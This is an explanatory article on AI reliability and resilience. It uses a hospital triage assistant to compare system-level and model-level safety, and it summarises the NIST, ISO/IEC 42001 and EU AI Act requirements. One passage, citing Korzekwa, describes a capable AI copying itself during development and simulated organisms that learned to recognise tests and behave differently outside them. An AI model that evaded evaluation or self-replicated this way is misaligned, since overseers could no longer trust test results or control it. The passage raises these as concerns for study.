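# Trustworthy AI frameworks and resilience by design: making AI reliable at the level of systems and organisations

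## Model, system and organisation: what robustness means at each level

A trustworthy AI framework is a law, standard or guideline that lists the properties an AI system should have, such as safety or transparency, and the processes meant to secure them. Resilience by design is an approach from engineering in which designers assume that parts of a system will fail and plan how to contain the failure, keep the service running and recover. Both apply when an organisation depends on AI for work that cannot simply stop, as in a hospital, bank or power grid.

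Both ideas apply to the AI system and the organisation around it as well as to the model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The system consists of the model and its data feeds, software, interface, users and operating procedures. The organisation decides on staffing, training, contracts and what happens when something breaks. Often one organisation, the provider, develops and supplies the model or system, and another, the deployer, uses it.

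### The triage assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort emergency patients by urgency. A nurse enters the patient's age and complaint, and bedside monitors send heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Software passes this data to a model on an outside provider's servers, which returns an urgency score. A screen then reorders the waiting list and raises an alert for anyone who should see a doctor at once. Before buying the assistant, the hospital tested the model on thousands of past cases, and it ranked them well.

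One night the feed from the monitors breaks. The software keeps sending the last oxygen reading it received, so a patient whose oxygen is falling looks stable, and the model gives a score that fits the old reading but not the patient's current condition. On another night the score is right and the alert appears, but the nurse has six patients at the desk and overlooks it. On a third night the provider's servers go down and no scores arrive. Such outages are quite ordinary. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time on 3 September 2026, as Schoon reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026).

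On all three nights the model is identical to the one that passed the test, so repeating the test would reveal nothing. It can even be hard to tell which part failed. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws a similar lesson from 150 production incidents, which it sorts into 23 failure modes by the boundary between components where each arose.

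### Robustness, reliability and resilience

Robustness means performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. Reliability is the probability of working correctly over a stated period under stated conditions. Resilience is the ability to absorb a failure, keep operating with reduced function, recover and adapt.

A model's robustness is fairly easy to measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run the same tasks under normal and altered conditions, for instance with reworded instructions or reordered data fields. They divide accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal conditions and cap the result at 1. A model that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that gets 60% right under both conditions scores 1, though it fails too often to be considered reliable. They also found, across 15 models and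 two benchmarks, that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their reliability score combines robustness, consistency across repeated runs, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results.

At the system level, robustness requires, for example, software that detects when an oxygen reading is twenty minutes old and marks the triage score as unsafe to use. The model cannot make up for a missing check, because a stale reading of 97% looks the same as a fresh one. At the organisational level, robustness means that the hospital's patients still see a doctor in roughly the right order when the provider is offline or half the night shift is ill. That depends on rosters, training and contracts, which software tests do not cover.

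Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer apply once the model, a prompt or a connected tool changes. "The assistant is 98% reliable" therefore means very little unless it is clear what counts as a failure, such as a wrong or late score, and which patients and period the figure covers.

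Engineers define resilience somewhat differently. *Understanding resilience* (2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, links reliability to internal faults and resilience to a system's ability to adapt to changes in its surroundings, including unforeseeable ones. It cites the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie's 2008 definition, "the persistence of dependability when facing changes". *Resilience by Design* (2025), from BCS, the British professional body for computing, emphasises withstanding disruption and recovering from it, if necessary while running at a reduced level. The definition above covers both adaptation and recovery, since a hospital needs to get through an outage and also change its procedures before the next one.

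Outside engineering, "resilience" has become a very loose term. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) collected the views of more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree. Some vendors use "AI resilience" for restoring data after an AI agent has deleted it, others for cyber defence or for proof of compliance. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", which concerns how societies cope with the technology. This section uses the engineering sense, in which a service that relies on AI is resilient if it keeps working when some part of it fails.

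### Steps in series

The triage assistant works only if several steps all succeed, an arrangement that engineers call a series. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, split an AI system into five such parts (data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people) and approximate its reliability over a period *t* by multiplying theirs:

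R(t) = R_data(t) × R_model(t) × R_compute(t) × R_software(t) × R_human(t)

If each of a service's five parts works correctly for 98% of patients, the whole service works for about 90% (0.98⁵). Making one of those parts, the model, perfect would raise this only to 92%.

Real services show the same pattern. OpenAI's public status page recently listed uptime of at least 99.55% for each of sixteen ChatGPT components, but 99.26% for ChatGPT as a whole.

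Now suppose a second nurse checks each final ranking and corrects 80% of the errors. The failure rate falls from 9.6% to 1.9%. To get the same result without the check, the hospital would have to raise the reliability of each of the five parts from 98% to 99.6%, which means removing four fifths of the failures in each. Much of resilience by design relies on the fact that one good check at the end can replace large improvements to the earlier parts.

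Multiplying the figures assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one part makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Mishra and colleagues note that this may not hold in highly integrated systems, and Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless evidence supports it. For the five steps, the assumption can overstate reliability only slightly. The chain works for 90.0% of patients if the failures never fall on the same patient and for 98% if they always do, so the product of 90.4% is close to the worst case. The assumption matters much more for the final check, because a second nurse who reads the same stale oxygen value will miss the same patient. If shared data cut the catch rate from 80% to 20%, the failure rate would be 7.7% instead of 1.9%. Such correlated failures are the main difficulty with backup models.

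### Availability and repair time

The series formula counts failures and ignores how long they last. For a service that people can repair, engineers also use availability, the share of time during which it works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a system runs normally before it fails, and MTTR is the mean time to repair it. If the assistant runs for 200 hours between failures and takes 4 hours to repair, its availability is 200/204, or 98.0%. It is therefore unavailable for about 172 hours a year.

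The hospital can raise this figure to 99.0% by either halving the repair time (200/202) or doubling the time between failures (400/404). The figure depends only on the ratio of the two times, so faster recovery can improve it as much as preventing failures. Faster recovery may also be easier to achieve, because a deployer has little influence over how often a provider's servers fail but much more over how quickly its own staff notice and switch to an alternative.

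In controlled fault-injection tests, *Compound AI System Reliability* found that three design patterns together reduced repair time by 71%: cutting off a failing component automatically, checking the quality of outputs between steps, and isolating components from one another. That reduction would raise the assistant's availability from 98.0% to 99.4% even if it failed just as often. Live services may gain less, because engineers who inject a fault already know what they are looking for.

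Systems with equal availability can still cause different amounts of harm. With the shorter repairs, the assistant fails about 43 times a year for two hours each time; with the longer intervals, it fails about 22 times for four hours. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), documents a similar contrast between real systems. Between January 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic had 303 disruptions of one to 24 hours, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. The totals are close, but the average disruption lasted 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 at OpenAI. A department that can manage by hand for three hours would cope better with the more frequent, shorter disruptions, but one that loses half an hour to confusion at every switch might prefer fewer, longer ones.

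### The resilience curve

Availability treats a service as either up or down. The resilience curve drops that simplification by plotting performance against time: it runs level, falls after a shock, reaches a low point and climbs back. Bruneau and colleagues introduced the basic measure in 2003 for earthquakes, and *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the method to them. If Q(t) is performance as a percentage of normal, the shock comes at t₀ and full recovery at t₁, then

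loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

This is the area above the curve and below the normal level. When performance drops instantly and recovers in a straight line, the area is a triangle.

Let Q be the share of emergency patients whom the department ranks correctly within ten minutes of arrival, relative to a normal night. If the provider goes down and nobody has practised working without the assistant, Q falls to 40% and climbs back steadily over eight hours. The loss is ½ × 60 × 8 = 240 percentage-point-hours, equivalent to 2.4 hours with no triage. In a department that has rehearsed a paper procedure, Q might fall only to 80% and recover in the same time, for a loss of 80. The assistant's availability is the same in both cases, but the rehearsed department loses a third as much.

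Much depends on what Q measures. The original measure tracked the condition of the physical assets, but *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) tracks the quality of the service they provide. Service quality seems the right choice for AI, because a hospital cares about its patients' order in the queue and only indirectly about a server.

The area alone can also mislead. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, lists the depth of the fall, its duration and the speed of recovery as further measures. In an emergency department, a deep, short fall can do more damage than a shallow, long one of equal area, because a patient with a heart attack cannot wait for the department to recover. Each curve also records only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that judging a system's general capacity to cope requires several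 curves from different disruptions. A hospital that came through a provider outage well has therefore learned little about how it would handle a broken feed.

Mishra and colleagues carry the curve over to AI with a formula that they adapt from work on infrastructure:

resilience = (Tᵢ + F·ΔT_f + R·ΔT_r) / (Tᵢ + ΔT_f + ΔT_r)

Here Tᵢ is the time before the incident, ΔT_f the length of the failure phase and ΔT_r the length of the recovery. F and R are the shares of normal performance that the system delivers in those two phases. If both are zero, the formula reduces to availability, and the triage assistant, with 200 good hours and 4 bad ones, scores 98.0%. If a fallback keeps half the service running during the 4 bad hours, the score is 202/204, or 99.0%. Repairing the fault in half the time, without a fallback, would also give 99.0%.

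### What public status data show, and what uptime leaves out

To test their approach, Mishra and colleagues took the roughly 90 incidents that OpenAI published on its status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024 and assigned each to one of their five parts. Software accounted for 42, computing infrastructure for 23 and the model for only 14. The ChatGPT software component failed most often, at 17 times or about once every ten days, and surges in demand were the most common cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), based on Microsoft's internal records, found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents in the company's language-model services. Both results support the view that a good model is only a small part of what makes a service dependable.

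The trial is still rough. The researchers inferred the failing part from short public notices and call their analysis subjective. They rounded repair times to whole days, so most came out as zero, which implies an availability of 100%. They also propose an "AI Resilience Index", the recovery rate divided by the frequency of failures, but do not calculate it for these data. The trial does show that anyone can estimate how often a provider reports trouble, but would need more detailed records to estimate how well the provider recovers.

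Uptime figures also differ widely. On a recent page, OpenAI reports 99.97% uptime for its programming interfaces and notes that this figure combines all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Wu's total incident time for OpenAI is nearly 6% of the hours in the period. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, since many incidents affect only one product, but a hospital that relies on that product would want to know both figures.

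The most serious omission is wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues define failure as any deviation from expected performance, so a period of incorrect outputs counts as downtime under their definition, but a status page records almost none of it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on the rules for operational resilience in finance, describes a service in this state as "continuously available and continuously wrong". Such silent degradation can go on for a long time before anyone notices. Status pages also leave out the people in the system. The 2024 analysis classifies four incidents as "human", but all four concern OpenAI's customer-support platform. In the triage example, a provider's status page would show only the third of the three nights. To see the other two, the hospital would have to compare the assistant's rankings with what later happened to the patients, and record which alerts its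 nurses acted on.

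## Why some argue that safety and robustness belong to the system, and what critics answer

The fault lay outside the model on all three of the emergency department's bad nights. Some engineers and researchers conclude more generally that safety is a property only a whole system can have. The claim comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed alongside complex technology in the twentieth century. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is one of its pioneers.

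### Safety as an emergent property

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call safety an emergent property and illustrate this with a valve. An engineer can examine a valve to learn how reliable it is, but not whether the plant is safe. That depends on how the valve interacts with the other parts and the surroundings, so the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, explain an emergent property as one that is easy to describe for the whole system but awkward to describe part by part. For example, "Patients see a doctor in order of urgency" is a simple statement about an emergency department, but turning it into separate requirements for the sensors, the model, the screen and the nurse would take pages.

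An accident can therefore happen while every part works as specified. Dulac and colleagues cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. During the descent the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs, and the movement produced a spurious signal. The programmers had learned from the spacecraft's designers that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but nobody had worked out how one would affect the other. The case of the frozen oxygen reading is similar, since the software passed on the last value it had and the model scored that value properly.

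Leveson's best-known lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this lesson and six others to AI, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates it with two examples. Reliability is not sufficient because a highly accurate facial recognition system can help its owner persecute a minority. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because fresh measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes, so reliability is not necessary either. The weather example depends on errors being noticed in time, whereas a triage score that is too low goes unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

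Kroll and colleagues seem to disagree with Dobbe, since they call component testing necessary but insufficient. The two positions are compatible if the hospital needs to know how often the model errs, even where it can tolerate a high error rate.

It is harder to say what "as specified" means for a model. Leveson, quoted by Dobbe, traces nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. But nobody writes down what a trained model should do for each patient; it learns from examples. If the hospital asks only for 95% correct rankings, a model that misranks every twentieth patient meets the specification, and a resulting death counts as an accident in which no component failed. If the hospital requires every ranking to be correct, the same death counts as a model failure. So the argument depends partly on how people write specifications,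 though the Mars case supports it either way. Kroll and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether Leveson's methods need changing for systems that learn from examples.

### The crash in Tempe

Kroll and colleagues take their cases from nuclear power, aviation, banking and other fields, and one concerns AI directly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

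The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when it detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 110 metres away. The driving system tracked her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, Uber had not programmed the system to react to people who cross outside a crosswalk, and the system kept changing its label for her. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken more than the braking system's specifications allowed, and Uber's design did not permit emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. Uber left that to the operator, who was looking at her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

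Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut back to one safety driver per test car. The unit that ran the tests had no standalone safety division.

Much of this went as designed, since the braking limits held and Volvo's system stayed off. Still, the case is less clear-cut than the Mars one, because the driving software misjudged what was in front of it and the operator neglected her job. Fixes at either level might have saved the woman. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this is the company's own estimate for a scenario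 its engineers had already studied.

The crash therefore supports the NTSB's finding that when developers expect a system to have flaws, the danger from those flaws depends on the safeguards around it. It does not show that the model was irrelevant. Uber had reduced the safeguards while the model was still unfinished.

### Whether organisations can prevent such accidents

If accidents arise from interactions, some may happen despite every precaution. The sociologist Charles Perrow came to that view after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures that coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any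 one of them alone, but together they produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow blames two features. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily follow. Tight coupling means that processes depend closely on one another, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow holds that serious accidents are rare but eventually inevitable in systems with both features, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once. Better management will not solve the problem, because the two features have conflicting requirements. Tight coupling requires fast central control, but only the staff on the spot can make sense of an unexpected interaction.

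Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, which do dangerous work with few accidents, and credited habits such as constant training and treating small anomalies as warnings. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Kroll and colleagues find similar habits among the engineers who keep large online platforms running. Some deliberately cause failures in live services to test resilience and rehearse recovery. Many also agree in advance how much failure they will accept before they postpone new features. This approach aims to keep failure at a tolerable level, though, and its success in limiting downtime is weak evidence that it would prevent rarer, more serious harms.

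Dulac and colleagues criticise both the high-reliability studies and Perrow. The organisations in those studies, they argue, were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can put off flying in bad weather. The sailor's authority is safe because the sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. They agree with Perrow that redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and extra safety devices, adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling, and those measures often reduce complexity.

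The evidence has not settled the dispute. Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, found high-reliability theory inadequate. A long safe record cannot refute a theory that predicts rare accidents, and a near miss can be taken as a warning or as proof that the defences held. Perrow's claim is also narrower than it is often taken to be. His entry describes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable results of large mistakes, and says that ordinary component failures cause far more accidents than unforeseen interactions do. Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, use Chernobyl as their main example of a disaster without a specific component failure. Much of that disagreement seems to depend on whether a bad design counts as a failed component.

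The health-care literature cites high-reliability theory more often than Perrow's, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019). Perrow's may be more practical for a hospital buying AI, because the hospital can choose how tightly to couple the assistant to everything else. If the assistant only reorders a list on a screen, a nurse can swap two patients in seconds. If the same score also assigned beds, called in staff and diverted ambulances, one wrong input would do much more damage before anyone noticed. The carrier's rule is also useful. Applied here, it could let any nurse move a patient up the list without permission but require a second opinion to move one down.

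### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion by looking instead at the information available to the model. A phishing email tells someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the person requesting the email need not show to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, someone producing disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

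Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to operate where attackers use the output, as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses do. They also see promise in monitoring accounts, since hundreds of requests can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single one.

Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies to accidents too, "though less strongly", and they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also say that studying the model makes sense when people rely on a flawed one for legal or medical advice. The triage assistant is much closer to those advice cases than to phishing.

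The argument is weaker for accidents. A phisher deliberately hides context from the model, but a hospital has every reason to supply it, so missing context in a hospital is often a design fault that someone can fix. For example, the hospital's software could send the time of each oxygen reading along with the value, and the provider could train the model to discount old readings.

### The case for working on the model

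Cullen O'Keefe (2024) objects to the blanket claim in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. The task is then to find the best place for each. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider work on models useless. One practical reason to side with O'Keefe is that a provider can correct how its model scores infants for every hospital at once. Otherwise each hospital has to invent and maintain its own workaround, and some will not.

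Dobbe's 2025 paper takes the strongest opposing position and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. A model built for any task has no defined use against which to judge it, and its developers cannot fully explain how it works, so Dobbe suggests simpler models for many safety-critical jobs. The first objection is weaker when a hospital gives a general model one narrow task with fixed inputs and outputs, because the hospital can then analyse that use, but the developers still cannot fully explain how the model works.

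Safeguards also have drawbacks, which grow as the model gets worse. Suppose a model scores 2% of urgent patients too low, and a nurse's check catches 80% of those errors. The department then misses 0.4% of urgent patients. A cheaper model that scores 10% too low would need a second check, equally good and independent of the first, to reach the same figure. If the second check misses many of the same errors as the first and catches only 20% of those that remain, the department misses 1.6% of urgent patients, four times as many. The nurse doing the first check also has five times as many errors to correct, which takes time from other patients. And each new safeguard can break, as the safety device at Three Mile Island did.

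Kroll and colleagues answer this objection with Leveson's argument that added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit description of the whole system and keep checking them against it, whereas controls added one by one gradually stop matching the system. This seems right, but it takes skilled staff and regular upkeep. A small hospital may have neither, so a better model is sometimes the cheaper safeguard.

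Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, raises a different objection, about very capable AI. Product safety assumes that a developer can build something, test it and release it if it passes, and that most harm comes after release. Korzekwa doubts both assumptions, because behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour in use, and a sufficiently capable system could cause harm during development, for instance by copying itself to other computers. In one of Korzekwa's examples, a researcher simulating evolution tried to weed out digital organisms that replicated too fast by measuring each new variant in an isolated test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating there, but replicated as before outside it. Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others.

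Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that testing a model before release cannot settle whether it is safe. They conclude that defences belong downstream, with the people who face the misuse, while Korzekwa wants them to begin upstream, during development. A system safety engineer could reply that a laboratory is a system too, with its own staff, networks and access rules. But the methods engineers developed for valves and software assume that parts do not change their behaviour in response to inspection or other safeguards, and Korzekwa worries about a model that works around them. Outside controls can limit the damage from such a model, but they cannot fully replace changing what it tends to do.

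Kroll and colleagues decline to enter this debate and reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI. That leaves Korzekwa's point about testing unanswered. His point does not depend on future AI, since the simulated organisms were far simpler than any current model.

### Inside or outside the model

Sorting the triage assistant's possible failures by where someone could repair them shows how far each side is right.

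| Failure | Repair outside the model | Repair inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers go down | A rehearsed manual procedure | None |
| A busy nurse overlooks an alert | More staff, or an alert that repeats | Fewer false alarms, which helps only indirectly |
| The oxygen reading is out of date | Software that rejects old readings | Training to discount old readings, if the model receives their times |
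| The model scores infants too low | A rule that sends every infant straight to a nurse | Retraining on more infants |
| The model learned the wrong target | Only to stop relying on the score | Retraining on the right target |
| The model misses a heart attack with no other visible sign | Only to stop relying on low scores | Retraining, if the data contain a usable signal |

The first two failures belong almost entirely to the system, and no progress in AI will remove them. The hospital and the provider can choose how to address an outdated reading or a known weakness with infants, and they should decide based on cost and speed. A hospital can introduce a rule about infants tonight, while retraining the model may take months but spares nurses the extra work the rule would create.

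The debate often confuses where a failure begins with where someone can best repair it. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health-care model that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The mistake was organisational, because people chose cost as a stand-in for illness, but the remedy was to change what the model learned.

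A hospital can deal with any failure of a model without changing the model, by no longer using it for that purpose. Dobbe's 2022 chapter describes two options for preventing a repeat of a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a crossing truck. One is to make the vision system detect such trucks, and the other is to confine it to situations where its errors cannot lead to danger. The second option is safe but gives up part of what the buyer paid for. If the hospital wants to keep using the model for the same purpose, and nobody else can spot its errors in time, only a better model will help.

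### Who answers for the system

When a whole system causes an accident, the blame often falls on the nearest person, Kroll and colleagues observe, even though it may seem that nobody is responsible. They use the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

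The NTSB also named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but in this case looking at the system made more people answerable. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's own decision to cross there. It addressed recommendations to Uber, the state, the federal road safety regulator and an association of motor vehicle administrators.

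Shared duties can still go undone because each party may assume another has taken them on. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy", and suspect people cling to the idea of a safe model partly because it would make liability simple. Dobbe argued in 2025 that once developers know how a model malfunctions in use, the harm is foreseeable, and lay users should not have to prevent it. That duty falls on those who develop or deploy the system, who are left to decide how to divide it.

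Leveson's remark that "blame is the enemy of safety" applies mainly to investigations, since staff who fear punishment stop reporting problems. It need not excuse everyone involved, because an organisation can still decide beforehand who must do what. High-reliability organisations, as Kroll and colleagues describe them, spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. A hospital's contract could make the provider accountable for scores based on valid readings. The hospital could also make its own IT department accountable for rejecting old readings, and authorise a named senior doctor to switch the assistant off. If an outdated oxygen value then harmed a patient, investigators would know whose check had failed, even if they also found that the night shift was two nurses short.

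## What the main trustworthy AI frameworks require

A hospital that divides duties with an AI provider by contract has to identify each duty itself and persuade the provider to accept it. Trustworthy AI frameworks assign some of these duties in advance. Three especially influential ones turn general principles into procedures: a voluntary risk framework from the US government, an international standard that auditors use to certify organisations, and a European law.

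### From principles to procedures

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) lists the guidelines' seven requirements as human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The expert group counted a fallback plan as part of technical robustness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles the same year, and its 2024 update of them includes robustness, security and safety.

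People readily agree with such lists but struggle to apply them. An engineer or inspector who reads only that a triage assistant should be robust does not learn what to build or check. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the remedy as breaking each requirement into tasks, documents and checks that someone can carry out and audit. For robustness, that means a set of tests, a list of the faults to test against and criteria for passing.

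They also explain why results are hard to standardise. A model can give different outputs for the same input, a small shift in the data can sharply lower its performance, and many benchmarks reward superficial pattern matching. It is easier to check whether an organisation looked for hazards, ran tests and kept records, but an organisation can do all three and still end up with a poor system.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

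The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations choose whether to use it, and NIST issues no certificates. It groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. The hospital would name the person who can switch the assistant off and prepare for failures of AI that it buys from others.
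- **Map** covers the context: what the system is for, who uses it, whom it affects and which outside parts it depends on. The hospital would record that every score relies on the monitor feed and the provider's servers.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking, before and after the system goes into use.
- **Manage** covers what to do about the risks, starting with the most serious. That includes how to respond and recover, and whether to use the system at all.

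Govern runs through the other three, and an organisation can go back to any function when something changes.

The framework also lists characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "valid" and "reliable". A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. "Reliable" has its usual engineering meaning. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the other characteristics and discusses robustness under the same heading. The hospital's test on past cases is evidence of validity, but only for patients and conditions like those in the records. NIST therefore wants organisations to document how far their results generalise.

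Under the heading "secure and resilient", resilience includes coping with unexpected changes and degrading safely, much as in engineering, and security adds protection against attackers. The frozen oxygen reading falls under resilience, although no attacker was involved. A hospital that gives the whole heading to its cybersecurity team could easily miss this kind of problem.

NIST tells organisations to decide and document how much risk they will tolerate, but does not set the level. In 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to problems such as confidently stated falsehoods and poorly vetted outside components. This profile would matter if the triage model were a language model. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation,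 diversity and climate change from the framework, which would not affect its treatment of reliability.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is an organisation's documented cycle of policies, responsibilities, checks and corrections. The system follows the plan-do-check-act cycle that ISO also uses for quality and information security.

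In the planning stage, the organisation defines which AI activities the management system covers, adopts a policy, assigns roles and sets objectives. It also assesses the risks and the likely effects on people, and chooses measures to deal with them. It then carries out the plan, monitors performance and audits itself. Senior managers review the findings. Finally, the organisation corrects what went wrong and removes the cause.

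After the night of the frozen oxygen reading, for example, the standard would require a hospital to do more than restart the feed. The hospital would have to ask why nobody noticed, look for similar faults elsewhere, make a change such as rejecting old readings, check later that the change worked, and keep records of each step.

An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as testing, event logs, data quality and suppliers. The organisation compares its chosen measures with this list and explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and leaves out.

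An outside auditor usually works in two stages. In the first, the auditor mainly reviews documents to see whether the management system is complete enough to audit. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the system. For the triage assistant, the auditor might ask for the risk assessment, the test results, the agreement with the provider and the minutes of the last management review, then pick one incident and trace what happened next. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

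A certificate shows that an organisation manages AI in an orderly way, and it covers only the activities within its stated scope. The auditor does not rerun the model on patients. A certificate held by the provider does not cover the hospital's own night shift. A hospital can also be certified while using a mediocre model, provided that it knows the model is mediocre and has decided how to handle that. Whether certified organisations get better results is a separate, empirical question.

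### What the EU AI Act requires of the provider

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include the emergency patient triage systems listed in its Annex III. An assistant like this one would probably also count as a medical device, which is a second route into the high-risk category. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes the provider of a system that is high-risk by both routes follow the assessment required by the product law. This matters because, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor under the Act itself, so the provider of a triage tool that was not a medical device would assess its own compliance.

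Article 9 of the amended Act (European Commission online edition) requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the assistant's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data from use. It must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then add controls for what remains, and finally give the hospital information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the assistant before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand.

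Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It would therefore cover an alert that is too faint for a busy department, but not a shortage of nurses.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

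The stop function has to bring the system to "a safe state", which is harder to define for a waiting list than for a machine with moving parts. If the screen keeps showing the last ranking, the ranking soon becomes outdated. If it reverts to order of arrival, a patient with a heart attack may wait behind one with a sprained ankle. The safest state is probably a blank list with a clear notice to triage by hand, but that works only if the nurses are ready to do so.

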